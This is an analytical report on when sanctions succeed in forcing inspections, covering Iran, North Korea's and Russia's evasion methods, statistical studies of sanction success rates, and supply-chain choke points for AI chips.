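Sanctions alone did not end the basic inspections. Iran allowed them through all four rounds of UN sanctions and the oil embargo, and for seven years after the United States left the agreement. In 2006 and 2021, it withdrew only the additional access it had granted voluntarily or in exchange for sanctions relief.

The withdrawal of sanctions relief best explains why inspectors lost their extra access in Iran in 2021. Iran's parliament explicitly made that access conditional on oil and banking relief, and Iran had waited almost three years for that relief to return. The assassination of Fakhrizadeh hastened the decision, but Iran's complaint about sanctions was much older. Since then the United States has had to persuade Iran that a new promise would outlast the president who made it. The memorandum tried to do this by offering money early and a binding Security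 Council resolution at the end.

Military attacks explain most of what has happened since June 2025. Inspections stopped within hours of each campaign. After the first, Iran reopened undamaged sites to inspectors but kept the bombed ones closed. It would have had little reason to treat the two groups differently if sanctions had been the main cause. After the second campaign, it closed nearly all the sites.

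Inspectors were still working in Iran when the bombing began in June 2025, which makes the Jewish Press's argument that openness is Iran's best protection against attack less convincing. Inspectors could now tell Iran's enemies, directly or through published reports, where the surviving uranium is. In November the American military was offering $20 million for information about the nuclear programme.

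If Iran thinks inspection would help the attackers choose targets, then q in the rule, the amount by which admitting inspectors lowers the chance of attack, is negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack would do Iran 100 units of harm, inspection raises the probability of attack by three percentage points, and admitting inspectors does 4 units of other harm. Relief must then be worth more than 7 units. With the earlier figures for the sanctions (S = 10 and p = 0.8), Iran would have to be almost 90 per cent sure of getting that relief, and it is hard to imagine Iran being that confident after 2018.

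The attacks don't make Iran's refusal lawful, because its safeguards agreement still applies. Iran had failed to explain the uranium found at undeclared sites long before the bombing, and it may want to keep the option of building a weapon. But the attacks gave it a better excuse to refuse inspection, and they would give even a government with nothing to hide a reason to hesitate.

The bombing set back enrichment more than sanctions had, because it destroyed or badly damaged the three plants known to be operating. In October 2026, Grossi told the Security Council that the agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged facilities (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*, 2026). But he was relying largely on satellite images, which cannot show what is inside a tunnel.

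## Evasion and enforcement

Iran could hold out under sanctions partly because Chinese refiners kept buying its oil. Other targets have also found buyers and suppliers, and each of these deals lowers p, the share of the full loss that a target suffers. North Korea has evaded UN sanctions since 2006 and still keeps inspectors out. Russia has faced much wider trade controls since 2022, and researchers can use other countries' customs records to estimate how many restricted goods still reach it.

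### How goods and money get through

A front company buys goods for a customer it does not name. A manufacturer in Germany may not know that its buyer in Hong Kong is acting for an arms factory. Often the goods first go lawfully to a third country, where a dealer sends them on. The exporting government's records show only the first shipment.

Smugglers move coal and oil by ship and disguise the voyages. Crews switch off the transmitters that report a ship's position, or move cargo between ships at sea so that no port records where it came from. The UN Panel of Experts, which investigated breaches of the North Korea sanctions, found tankers passing fuel through several ships in turn. It also counted 14 ships that North Korea acquired in a single reporting period.

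False papers can hide where a cargo comes from. In 2018 South Korea's customs service found that importers had used false certificates of Russian origin to bring in about 35,000 tonnes of North Korean coal, which had passed through Russian ports.

Stealing cryptocurrency avoids customs. Hackers break into a company that holds digital money and transfer it to accounts they control. They still need brokers and banks to turn it into ordinary money, and governments have the best chance of stopping them at that stage.

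### Ten resolutions on North Korea

Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, now track these breaches together as the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). Its first report, *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), counts ten sanctions resolutions between October 2006 and December 2017, a period in which North Korea carried out six nuclear tests.

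The early resolutions dealt mainly with weapons and left most ordinary trade alone. But in November 2016 the Security Council capped North Korea's coal exports, its largest source of foreign money, at 7.5 million tonnes or about $400 million a year, whichever was lower. In August 2017 it banned them completely, and a month later it banned textile exports. In December it cut North Korea's permitted imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year and gave other countries two years to send North Korean workers home. The UN 1718 Committee (2024), which oversees these measures, described them as the most comprehensive UN sanctions in force.

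China enforced the trade bans on North Korea at first, and they did a lot of damage. Its reported exports fell from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to about $240 million in 2018, according to South Korean estimates.

In February 2019, at a summit with President Trump in Hanoi, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle the Yongbyon complex, and his foreign minister said American experts could be present. In return, Kim wanted the UN Security Council to lift the main civilian trade sanctions of 2016 and 2017. Trump refused, because North Korea was also enriching uranium elsewhere and would have kept its existing weapons. Kim's decision to bargain over these sanctions in particular is good evidence that they hurt North Korea. His offer was also the closest the sanctions came to getting outsiders back into Yongbyon, though it was on North Korea's terms and covered only that complex.

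A year later North Korea closed its borders against Covid-19 and its trade shrank further, so it is hard to say how much of the later decline the sanctions caused.

### What North Korea earns by evasion

North Korea now brings in more from stealing cryptocurrency than it did from its reported exports in 2018. MSMT's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) estimates that North Korean hackers stole at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Most of the 2025 amount came from a single theft of $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit. The US government later put the total for 2025 above $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

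North Korea cannot spend all of that money, because brokers take a share and some of it is hard to convert. The second MSMT report found that it had used at least fifteen Chinese banks to launder money from thefts and from computer work done abroad under false identities. Twenty years after Banco Delta Asia, its agents still depend on banks in China and have found enough of them to keep laundering money.

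MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that North Korea's government earned $450 million to $800 million from labourers abroad in 2025. It puts their number at between 35,600 and 101,280, in at least 17 countries, with nearly all of them in China and Russia. Some news reports gave only the upper figure for the number of workers. The range is too wide to show whether enforcement is improving. In March 2024, the UN panel had counted more than 100,000 workers in about 40 countries. Some governments may have sent North Korean workers home since then, or the two bodies may have counted differently.

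The team also describes how Russia helps to hide North Korean labourers. The Russian government created a scheme under which labourers enter on student visas, and some North Koreans make military drones in Russian factories.

Arms sales are the hardest part to value. One MSMT government says Russian ships carried as many as 9 million artillery shells and rockets from North Korea in 2024. The Open Source Centre, a British research group, estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million over the longer period from August 2023 to March 2025. Even the lower figure is a huge breach of the arms embargo, but no one outside the two governments knows what Russia paid. Russia paid partly in air defence equipment, and the MSMT says Russia also gave North Korea data that improved the guidance of North Korean missiles.

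### Russia closes the UN panel

The Security Council created the Panel of Experts in 2009 and renewed its mandate every year. The panel published 20 reports. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, while China abstained and the other thirteen members voted in favour. The mandate ran out on 30 April.

Russia said the panel had come to serve Western interests, and it wanted the sanctions to have an end date. The MSMT says Russia acted to avoid scrutiny, because the panel had begun to investigate Russia's arms trade with North Korea. The MSMT's members are hardly neutral about Russia, but the panel's own work supports their claim. *UN Panel of Experts* (2024), by the specialist North Korea website 38 North, notes that the panel's last report discusses two Russian ships, the Angara and the Maria, at length. The Angara had carried hundreds of containers from the North Korean port of Rajin to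 Russia.

The panel's closure left the sanctions in force but made breaches easier to hide. Governments are supposed to tell the 1718 Committee how much refined oil they send to North Korea. For 2024 their reports added up to about 60 per cent of the permitted 500,000 barrels. The Open Source Centre and the BBC used satellite images to track 43 visits by North Korean tankers to one Russian oil terminal between March and October, and estimated that the tankers had collected more than a million barrels. The official total is plainly too low, although the exact amount depends on how full the ships were.

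Eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) in October 2024 outside the UN, so Russia cannot veto it. It has published reports on arms, on cyber theft and, in September 2026, on labour. Before publishing the labour report, it warned 35 countries of its findings and gave them a chance to reply. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) called the cyber report one of the most comprehensive overviews of its subject.

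The team has less authority than the panel had. It relies heavily on what its member governments choose to share, and a country it accuses can dismiss it as partisan. The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026) reported that North Korea called the labour report illegal. The team's members still want the panel back, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*.

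There is little sign that the Council will agree. Its committee on North Korea apparently still had no chair when Security Council Report published the *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Governments that want to punish breaches have been acting outside the Council. The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026) reported that the eleven countries and the EU welcomed new American, Australian and European sanctions over cyber activity and overseas workers in October 2026.

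### No inspectors since 2009

IAEA inspectors have not been in North Korea since 2009, and its weapons programme has grown in that time. In April 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, cited an estimate of "a few dozen warheads", according to Euronews (2026). In August the agency reported a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon, which it had identified by comparing satellite images with North Korean state media photographs of a visit by Kim Jong Un. The building has room for up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026). The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reported that by late October North Korea had also finished the outside of an extension to the original plant.

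The harshest sanctions came seven years after the inspectors had left, so at most they could have brought inspectors back. Besides access, the Council demanded that North Korea give up all its nuclear weapons, which its leaders see as their protection against the United States. In the rule given earlier, that demand makes C, what North Korea would lose by complying, far larger than it would be for a visit to Yongbyon. Better enforcement would have raised p, but it is doubtful that any level of p would have been enough.

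North Korea may now expect sanctions relief without complying. Experts cited in The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) think it wants recognition as a nuclear state so that it can then demand an end to the sanctions. The nuclear programme might have grown faster without the sanctions, since money and parts would have been easier to get. Slowing the programme would count as a success, but the effect cannot be measured without inspectors in the country.

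### Measuring what reaches Russia

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures soon after it invaded Ukraine, so researchers use the records of the countries that trade with it. The exporting and importing countries should both record each shipment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Germany used to send Kyrgyzstan $5 million of electronics a year and now records $50 million. If Kyrgyz customs record only $10 million arriving, the other $40 million went somewhere else. If Kyrgyz exports of the same goods to Russia have also jumped, some of the electronics that arrived were probably sent on there.

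A gap between the exporting country's trade records and the importing country's does not prove smuggling. Import values usually include freight and insurance while export values do not, and officials in the two countries may classify the same machine differently. Researchers therefore check whether the gap widened after the sanctions began, and whether it widened more for banned goods than for permitted ones.

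Economists at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development found that additional Western exports reached Russia through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan in 2022, but replaced only a small part of what the West had previously sold to Russia directly. China and Hong Kong became much more important suppliers to Russia, including of Western brands.

The Kyiv School of Economics, which favours stricter enforcement, used Russian customs declarations to study the goods that matter most for weapons, such as chips and navigation equipment. It found that Russia imported about $8.8 billion of them in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10 per cent less than before the invasion.

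That figure understates the effect of the controls, because Russia was paying more for each item. If spending falls by 10 per cent while prices rise by half, the quantity falls by 40 per cent. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that the prices China charged Russia for export-controlled goods rose by 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, while the prices of similar goods it sold elsewhere rose by 9 per cent. Some of the difference may reflect better models or general inflation in Russia's trade, but much of it probably compensated sellers for risk. The controls acted like a heavy tax that Russia's arms industry could afford.

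In December 2023 the United States threatened secondary sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Chinese and Turkish banks began to delay or reject Russian payments, including many for harmless goods. According to an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, China's exports to Russia of the most sensitive items fell from over $600 million in December to roughly $300 million a month in the spring. December was an unusually high month, so this comparison overstates the policy's effect. Traders then turned to smaller banks and paid middlemen to arrange transfers, and general Chinese exports to Russia recovered later in the year. The threat still achieved more in a few months than repeated requests to the governments concerned.

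### The oil price cap and the tankers that avoid it

Western governments wanted to reduce Russia's oil income without causing a worldwide shortage. From December 2022 the G7 countries, the EU and Australia let their companies ship and insure Russian crude for buyers in other countries only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. Western insurers covered most of the world's tankers, so the price limit seemed to give these governments control over most of the trade.

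Russia responded by assembling a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers with obscure owners and non-Western insurance. A ship that uses no Western services can carry oil sold at any price. Some traders also kept Western insurance by stating a false price or charging the buyer separately for inflated shipping costs.

The EU and Britain lowered their price cap on Russian crude oil to $47.60 a barrel in September 2025. The EU then set it at $44.10 from February 2026, using a formula that keeps it 15 per cent below the recent market price. The United States did not lower its cap. A lower cap does not affect tankers that already ignore the higher one, so governments have turned to sanctioning individual ships. At the start of 2026 the EU's list held almost 600.

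The effect of a listing depends on who makes it. In 2024 and 2025 many tankers listed by the United States stopped working, because ports and buyers feared secondary sanctions. Tankers listed only by the EU or Britain were more likely to keep operating. The price cap and the listings have forced Russia to sell at a discount and spend heavily on ships, but it has kept exporting. When fighting closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, importers short of Gulf oil had more reason to buy from Russia, regardless of the rules.

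### Why other countries help

The political scientist Bryan Early studied who had helped the targets of American sanctions since 1950. His book *Busted Sanctions* distinguishes countries that helped for profit from those that helped for political reasons.

When a large economy stops selling to a target, prices there rise and anyone still willing to sell can earn more. Early found that the firms that take up this trade are often from countries on good terms with the country imposing the sanctions. Dubai, in the United Arab Emirates, became a main channel for goods to Iran while the Emirates were hosting American forces. A friendly government can expect the United States to hesitate before punishing it, and its firms already have the ports and banks they need.

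Governments that help a sanctioned state for political reasons are rarer than commercial partners, and they may lose money by helping. The Soviet Union bought Cuban sugar at inflated prices for decades and supplied cheap oil because it wanted an ally close to the United States. Early found that a target with a patron of this kind, or with many commercial partners, is much less likely to give in.

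Companies and governments that help others evade sanctions call for different treatment. A bank in Istanbul that earns a small fee on Russian payments will stop if it might lose its dollar accounts. That threat will not stop Russia's government from helping North Korea, because it needs the ammunition and is already under heavy sanctions. Russia helps partly as a political favour and partly in exchange for ammunition, so its help might decline if the war in Ukraine ended. China has a longer-lasting motive, since it fears that North Korea might collapse and leave American troops near its border.

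### Small goods and bulk cargo

A medium-sized tanker holds about 730,000 barrels of oil, which weigh 100,000 tonnes and are worth about $44 million at $60 a barrel. Suppose a processor weighs 10 grams and sells for $100. Processors worth $44 million would weigh 4.4 tonnes, and a single lorry could carry them. A smuggler could also split them among hundreds of ordinary parcels, and customs officers open only a small share of those. The same arithmetic applies to AI chips.

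Electronics are also hard to recognise as military goods, because a missile may use the same chip as a washing machine. Conflict Armament Research, a British group that examines weapons left on battlefields, found recently made foreign components in North Korean missiles fired at Ukraine. A mark on one missile suggested that North Korea had built it in 2024. North Korea's factories could still get current parts through dealers abroad after 18 years of UN sanctions.

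Tankers are much easier to see from space than shipments of electronics, yet Russian oil still reached North Korea. Satellite images help only if some government is able and willing to stop the ship. The problem with bulk cargo is usually finding such a government, whereas investigators may never learn that a shipment of electronics took place.

### What enforcement requires

Investigators need customs data while there is still time to act. Published trade records often appear months after the goods have moved, and they do not name the firms. Governments that share individual customs declarations can notice, for instance, that a company registered last month in Bishkek has ordered more aircraft electronics than the whole country used the year before. Investigators then have to trace the serial numbers and question the seller.

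Penalties work best on intermediaries that are hard to replace. Anyone can register a new front company within days, so sanctioning the old one achieves little. A bank with dollar accounts, a large electronics distributor or a tanker owner has more to lose and cannot easily reappear under another name. Punishing them also creates problems for the country imposing the sanctions, because some are from friendly countries and others will drop lawful customers out of caution.

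Finally, monitoring has to continue after governments' attention has moved elsewhere. The UN panel's mandate expired every year unless the Council renewed it, so a single veto could end the panel. The sanctions themselves had no end date, so Russia could not end them alone. The Council could have protected the panel the same way by letting it continue until a resolution closed it. Russia might still have blocked the appointment of its experts, as happened to the panel on Iran. A body outside the UN avoids both problems, but it has no right to demand answers from countries that never joined it.

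## What statistical studies say about when sanctions work

The sanctions on Cuba, Iraq and North Korea are famous partly because they went on for so long without success. Disputes that ended within months attracted less attention, so anyone who judges sanctions by the well-known cases will probably be too pessimistic. Since the 1980s researchers have tried to avoid this bias by collecting as many cases as they can and scoring the result of each. The success rates they report range from about 4 per cent to more than 50 per cent, because they disagree about which cases to include and what counts as success.

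No published dataset appears to treat demands for inspection as a separate category. The statistics describe sanctions in general, so they are a guide to refused inspections only to the extent that disputes over inspection resemble other disputes.

### Scoring a success

Most later researchers have used the collection of sanctions cases in Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues' *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007). It covers 174 cases, from the blockade of Germany in the First World War to a threat against Ecuador in 2000. Some cases had several targets or goals, so there are 204 observations in total.

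The researchers give each observation two marks from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiply the marks and call a score of 9 or more a success, so both marks must be at least 3. If a sender achieved everything it wanted (4) but mainly by military means (2), the score is 8 and the sanctions count as a failure.

By this standard, sanctions succeeded in 70 of the 204 observations, or 34 per cent. Senders got at least part of what they wanted in 54 per cent. In about 40 observations, then, the sender made progress but the researchers judged that sanctions had contributed little to it.

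Both marks are judgements, and the one for contribution is harder because it depends on what the target would have done without sanctions. Scholars still disagree about why Libya opened its weapons sites in 2003, so they would give that case different marks.

The scoring also doesn't show how often demands for access succeed. When a sender wants several things, Hufbauer and colleagues usually score the most difficult one, so a demand for inspectors is not scored separately from the larger demand for disarmament. They put efforts to stop nuclear weapons programmes in a class called "military impairment", along with both world wars. The 31 per cent success rate for that class is therefore a poor estimate of how often sanctions get inspectors into a nuclear plant.

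### Pape's recount

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined an earlier edition of the collection, which listed 40 of its 115 cases as successes. He accepted only five. He argued that force had directly or indirectly settled 18 of the others. In eight he found no evidence that the target had made the concession, six were not economic sanctions by his definition, and three were unclear. That is a success rate of about 4 per cent, or nearly 5 per cent if the total excludes the six cases that were not sanctions. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, disputed the recount, and Pape defended it in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

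Much of the gap arises because the two sides asked different questions. Hufbauer and colleagues count sanctions as successful if they made a modest contribution to the outcome, even when military force also played a part. Pape asked what sanctions achieve by themselves, and he deliberately left aside whether they make force more effective. His figure is therefore more relevant to a government that has ruled out war.

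Pape also excludes both trade disputes and efforts to weaken an enemy's armed forces by damaging its economy. He therefore does not count an embargo that only slows a weapons programme as a success, however well it works. He would probably also exclude the American pressure over Chinese auditors because it was an economic dispute, although it produced some of the clearest gains in access.

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium scores sanctions separately on coercion, constraint and signalling, so an embargo that slows a weapons programme can score well on constraint even if the sites stay closed to inspectors. Only the coercion score is closely related to whether inspectors get in.

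The newer Global Sanctions Data Base starts in 1950 and includes far more cases. It lists three times as many sanctions programmes in force in 2023 as in 2013. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions* (Djankov and Su, 2024) cites an analysis of these data in which the average success rate was about a third. That is close to Hufbauer's figure, although the two collections cover different periods and types of case.

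### Threats that work leave no sanctions to count

A government that expects to give in to sanctions has good reason to give in before they start. If it does, a dataset that covers only imposed sanctions will leave out that success.

In a hypothetical example, a sender threatens 100 governments with sanctions over a policy. Sixty care little about the policy and 40 are determined to keep it. The threat alone persuades 50 of the 60 and none of the 40. The sender then imposes sanctions on the remaining 50 governments, and 12 give in: eight of the ten that care little and four of the 40 that are determined. A study of only the imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 24 per cent, but threats and sanctions together worked on 62 of the 100 governments.

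Now suppose none of the 100 governments believes the threat, so the sender has to impose sanctions on all of them. If each group gives in at the same rate as before, 48 of the 60 and four of the 40 will yield. The measured success rate more than doubles to 52 per cent, even though the sender has imposed 50 more sets of sanctions and persuaded ten fewer governments. A low success rate for imposed sanctions can therefore be a sign that the threats are working.

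The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset addresses this problem by including threats as well as imposed sanctions. Counting both raises the success rate above 50 per cent, according to Iacoviello. This figure may overstate the effect of threats, because a government that changes course after a threat may have been about to do so anyway. TIES also cannot include governments that foresaw the risk of sanctions and avoided provoking a threat.

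### Miller's study of nuclear programmes

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, looked for those missing governments. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the threat of American sanctions against new nuclear weapons programmes believable. Miller compared countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, compiled a list of American nonproliferation sanctions, and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail.

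Nicholas Miller found that the threat of sanctions deterred countries that depended on the United States for trade and security from starting a nuclear weapons programme. Those that went ahead were isolated governments with less to lose, and imposing sanctions on them did not stop their programmes. A Brown University profile, *Nicholas Miller*, reports that nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple in the decades after that. South Korea and Taiwan had already begun, but held back because they did not want to damage their ties with Washington.

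Another possible explanation is that a country under American military protection has less need of its own bomb and may fear losing that protection more than losing trade. Miller counts both military and economic dependence, so his result does not isolate the effect of a purely economic threat. Still, reviewers of his later book in a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, were largely persuaded that American sanctions had limited the spread of nuclear weapons.

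Miller studied decisions to build weapons, not decisions to refuse inspectors, but a similar sorting probably takes place with inspections. Governments with a lot to lose mostly let inspectors in without resisting, so the evidence on imposed sanctions comes from North Korea and a few others. The law on Chinese auditors also fits this pattern, because inspectors got in before the United States had used it to ban trading in any company's shares.

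### Combining 37 studies

Researchers can use the same dataset and still disagree about what makes sanctions succeed. *Revisiting Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Drury, 1998) reanalysed the Hufbauer data with a different statistical method and found that most of the conditions its compilers recommended had no significant effect.

*A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions* (Demena and van Bergeijk, 2025) combines 334 estimates from 37 studies published between 1985 and 2018 to try to settle some of these disagreements. It examines how much the two countries traded beforehand, how friendly they were, and how long the sanctions lasted.

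They first had to allow for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results and of researchers to put uninteresting ones in a drawer. A result usually counts as statistically significant if it is about twice its standard error, a measure of its imprecision. A study with a standard error of 0.1 needs to find an effect of about 0.2, while a study with a standard error of 0.5 needs an effect of about 1. If significant results are more likely to appear in print, the imprecise studies that do appear will tend to report larger effects. The basic model looks for this pattern:

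effect = β₀ + β₁ × SE + error

SE is the standard error. If β₁ differs from zero, reported effects vary with the standard error, which suggests bias. β₀ is the effect that a perfectly precise study would find. Demena and van Bergeijk then give precise studies more weight and add details such as each study's data and method to explain why results differ.

A meta-analysis of published studies found that sanctions succeeded more often when the countries had traded heavily, when they had been on good terms, and when the episode ended quickly. The studies exaggerated all three effects, by amounts that meta-analysts would call modest to substantial, but the effects remained after correction.

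The 37 studies draw heavily on the same data. Versions of the Hufbauer data supplied 84 per cent of the estimates for duration, 69 per cent of those for prior relations and just over half of those for trade. Any mistake in the original scoring therefore affects much of the evidence. Estimates based on TIES were consistently smaller.

The result for trade is the least certain. It is positive only in a model that adjusts for many features of the studies, and a different choice of features might change it. Before any correction, the average estimate was slightly negative, which would mean that more trade made sanctions less likely to succeed. But that average is hard to interpret because some studies measured the volume of trade and others measured its share of the target's total trade.

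### Grading the conditions

In the grades below, "strong" means that several kinds of evidence support the same conclusion, and "mixed" means that good evidence conflicts or varies with the type of case. "Weak" means that researchers have hardly tested the condition or have measured something else. A condition with weak evidence may still be important.

| Condition expected to help | Evidence |
|---|---|
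| The sender makes a small demand | Strong |
| The target depends on the sender | Strong |
| The target is a democracy | Mixed |
| Many countries impose the sanctions | Mixed |
| The target has few alternative suppliers | Mixed |
| The sender acts quickly | Weak |
| The target believes that relief will follow | Weak |

The success rates that Hufbauer and colleagues report, in per cent, bear on both of the conditions with strong evidence:

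| Sender's goal | Observations | All targets | Friendly targets | Neutral targets | Hostile targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 43 | 51 | 50 | 68 | 13 |
| Change of regime | 80 | 31 | 46 | 22 | 15 |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 19 | 21 | 20 | 33 | 0 |
| Military impairment | 29 | 31 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Other major policy change | 33 | 30 | 56 | 29 | 0 |
| All goals | 204 | 34 | 46 | 33 | 19 |

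**Size of the demand.** Sanctions succeeded about half the time when the demand was modest, such as freeing a political prisoner, and about 30 per cent of the time when it was larger. The difficulty of the goal still mattered when Hufbauer and colleagues allowed for other factors. One reason for caution is that researchers classify demands after they know how the dispute ended, and may be tempted to call a demand modest because the target gave in.

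Djankov and Su classify goals differently, arguing that sanctions work against war and terrorism, where results are easy to measure, but tend to fail when the goal is human rights or democracy. Their regressions do not support this very well. The regressions mainly show that countries in worse condition are more likely to be under sanctions, which is better evidence of whom senders choose to punish than of whether the punishment works. Iacoviello cites a success rate of about 40 per cent for human rights sanctions, counting partial successes.

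A demand for access can fall at either end of this scale. Asking for an accounting firm's work papers is a modest demand, while asking to inspect the palaces where Saddam Hussein slept was a major one.

**Dependence.** Friendly targets gave in more than twice as often as hostile ones. Seven of the nine successes against hostile targets involved military force or the threat of it. Successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3 per cent of its national income, compared with 1.6 per cent for failed ones. These averages exclude the UN embargo on Iraq because its costs were so extreme. Miller's study and the meta-analysis support the same conclusion in different ways. Trade alone is a weaker predictor, since senders accounted for 33 per cent of the target's trade in successful cases and 29 per cent in failures.

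Even heavy losses often fail to change a government's policy. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2025) reviewed recent research on the economic effects of sanctions in *Economic Sanctions*. In passages quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist, they describe the harm to targets as large and often long-lasting but very uneven, while the harm to senders tends to be small and brief. They suggest that political scientists had long understood that costly sanctions may achieve nothing politically, and that economists were slower to accept this.

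Researchers disagree about how much harm sanctions do. Djankov and Su report one estimate that sanctions imposed by many countries reduce a target's output by about a quarter over ten years. They also report an estimate, covering all types of sanction, that income per person falls by 0.39 per cent with no lasting effect.

**Regime type.** Sanctions succeeded against 47 per cent of democracies and 28 per cent of autocracies in the Hufbauer data. An elected government must worry about voters who lose their jobs, while a dictator can make his opponents bear the losses. But sanctions meant to impair the target's military worked against 37 per cent of autocracies and no democracies. Democracies are also more likely to be friends of the countries that impose most sanctions, so some of the apparent effect of regime type may come from dependence on those countries. Iacoviello also cites research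 suggesting that autocrats who lack legitimacy may be more vulnerable than elected governments when the economy declines.

**Number of senders.** Studies disagree on whether sanctions work better when more countries impose them, which leaves the target fewer places to trade. Hufbauer and colleagues found the same average level of international cooperation in successes and failures, 2.1 on a scale of 1 to 4. Successes had more cooperation than failures when the goal was military impairment or another major policy change, but less when the demand was modest. Iacoviello cites a review that found significantly higher success rates for sanctions imposed by several countries.

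Selection may explain part of the conflict between findings. A government that wants a small concession from a dependent neighbour does not need a coalition. Coalitions tend to form for harder problems, so they may have a poor record even if they help. Building a coalition also takes time, and its members may agree only on sanctions too mild to have much effect.

In data from Hufbauer and colleagues, sanctions succeeded less often when another government openly gave the target economic or military aid. Their percentages imply success in about 20 per cent of observations with such aid and 38 per cent of those without it. Bryan Early's work on American sanctions shows a similar pattern.

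The Hufbauer measure leaves out smuggling and covert finance, however, so it misses much of what kept Iraq and North Korea supplied. A long, unsuccessful embargo also gives a rival power more time and reason to step in, so cause and effect can run in both directions. The evidence that alternative markets reduce economic harm is better. Djankov and Su cite a study of Iranian exporters which found that two thirds of the non-oil exports hit by sanctions in 2008 went to other countries instead, and that total exports rose.

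Successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.4 years. Hufbauer and colleagues advise senders to impose the full penalty at once, and Demena and van Bergeijk also conclude that sanctions should be quick. But both studies measured how long sanctions lasted, not how quickly the sender acted.

Suppose half of all targets give in after a year and the other half never do, regardless of the sender's timing. Successful sanctions will last one year, and failed ones will last until the sender gives up, perhaps after ten years. Short episodes will then be correlated with success, even though acting faster would have made no difference.

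The argument for speed rests mostly on individual cases. Iacoviello points to the gradual sanctions on Russia after 2014, which gave it eight years to prepare for the much harsher ones of 2022. Delay does less harm when the target cannot use the time to find a substitute, as with the law on Chinese auditors, which allowed three years and still worked.

Iraq shows how much a credible promise of sanctions relief can matter, but no variable in the Hufbauer data measures whether the target believed the sender's promises. The variables describe trade, alliances, costs and political systems.

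Miller (2019) recommends prompt, meaningful sanctions relief after a nuclear bargain, for example by using government export credits to bring companies back. He also suggests that a sender may have to lift sanctions imposed over other disputes. The advice is sensible and Iran's experience supports it, but no one has yet tested it across many cases.

Researchers can rarely read a government's private discussions, so they would have to judge credibility from outside. They could record whether sanctions relief was automatic or needed another vote, whether it depended on settling unrelated disputes, and whether the sender had kept earlier promises. To study inspections, they would also need a list of refusals that includes those that ended after a threat and those that nobody punished.

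## What sanctions can deny to an owner of AI compute

Sanctions have worked best against targets that depended on the sender. The owner of an AI data centre depends on a handful of foreign companies each time it buys more chips, but depends on them much less once the chips are running. It is therefore easier for a sender to stop a data centre from growing than to shut it down.

### The narrow points in the supply chain

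Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips but does not make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures almost all of the world's advanced logic chips, which do the calculating. It prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that sit beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists only three producers of this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a single package, and no other company does this at a comparable scale.

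The United States can reach most of this chain even where the factories are abroad. Under its foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over foreign-made chips if their makers used certain American technology or tools. It can therefore forbid TSMC from filling an order from a Chinese customer.

| What the target loses | Who could cut it off | When it would hurt | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
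| New chips and designs | United States | At the next expansion | Chinese designs, rented chips, smuggled chips |
| Fabrication and packaging | Taiwan, United States | Within months | Chinese factories, with lower output |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands, United States | After years, or sooner if repairs stop | Older machines already in China |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | When stockpiles run out | Chinese memory, which is less advanced |
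| Servers | Taiwan, United States | At the next expansion | Other assemblers, including Chinese ones |
| Cloud rental | The host country, United States | The same day | Another cloud company |
| Software updates | The chip's designer | Gradually | Old versions, or the target's own software |
| Power equipment | Several countries | At the next building project | Many makers, including Chinese ones |

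The timings are rough judgements, based on how long each product lasts or how quickly a buyer uses it up. Denying different products also hurts different targets. A ban on lithography machines hurts a country that wants to make its own chips, but does not affect a data centre in Malaysia that buys its chips from Nvidia.

A chip factory can keep using old lithography machines for years, but the machines need maintenance. An earlier version of the Match Act, a bill before Congress, would have stopped companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the version congressional leaders accepted in December 2026 only requires these companies to get American permission first. ASML expects about 20 per cent of this year's revenue to come from China, so it has a strong interest in keeping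 such rules loose.

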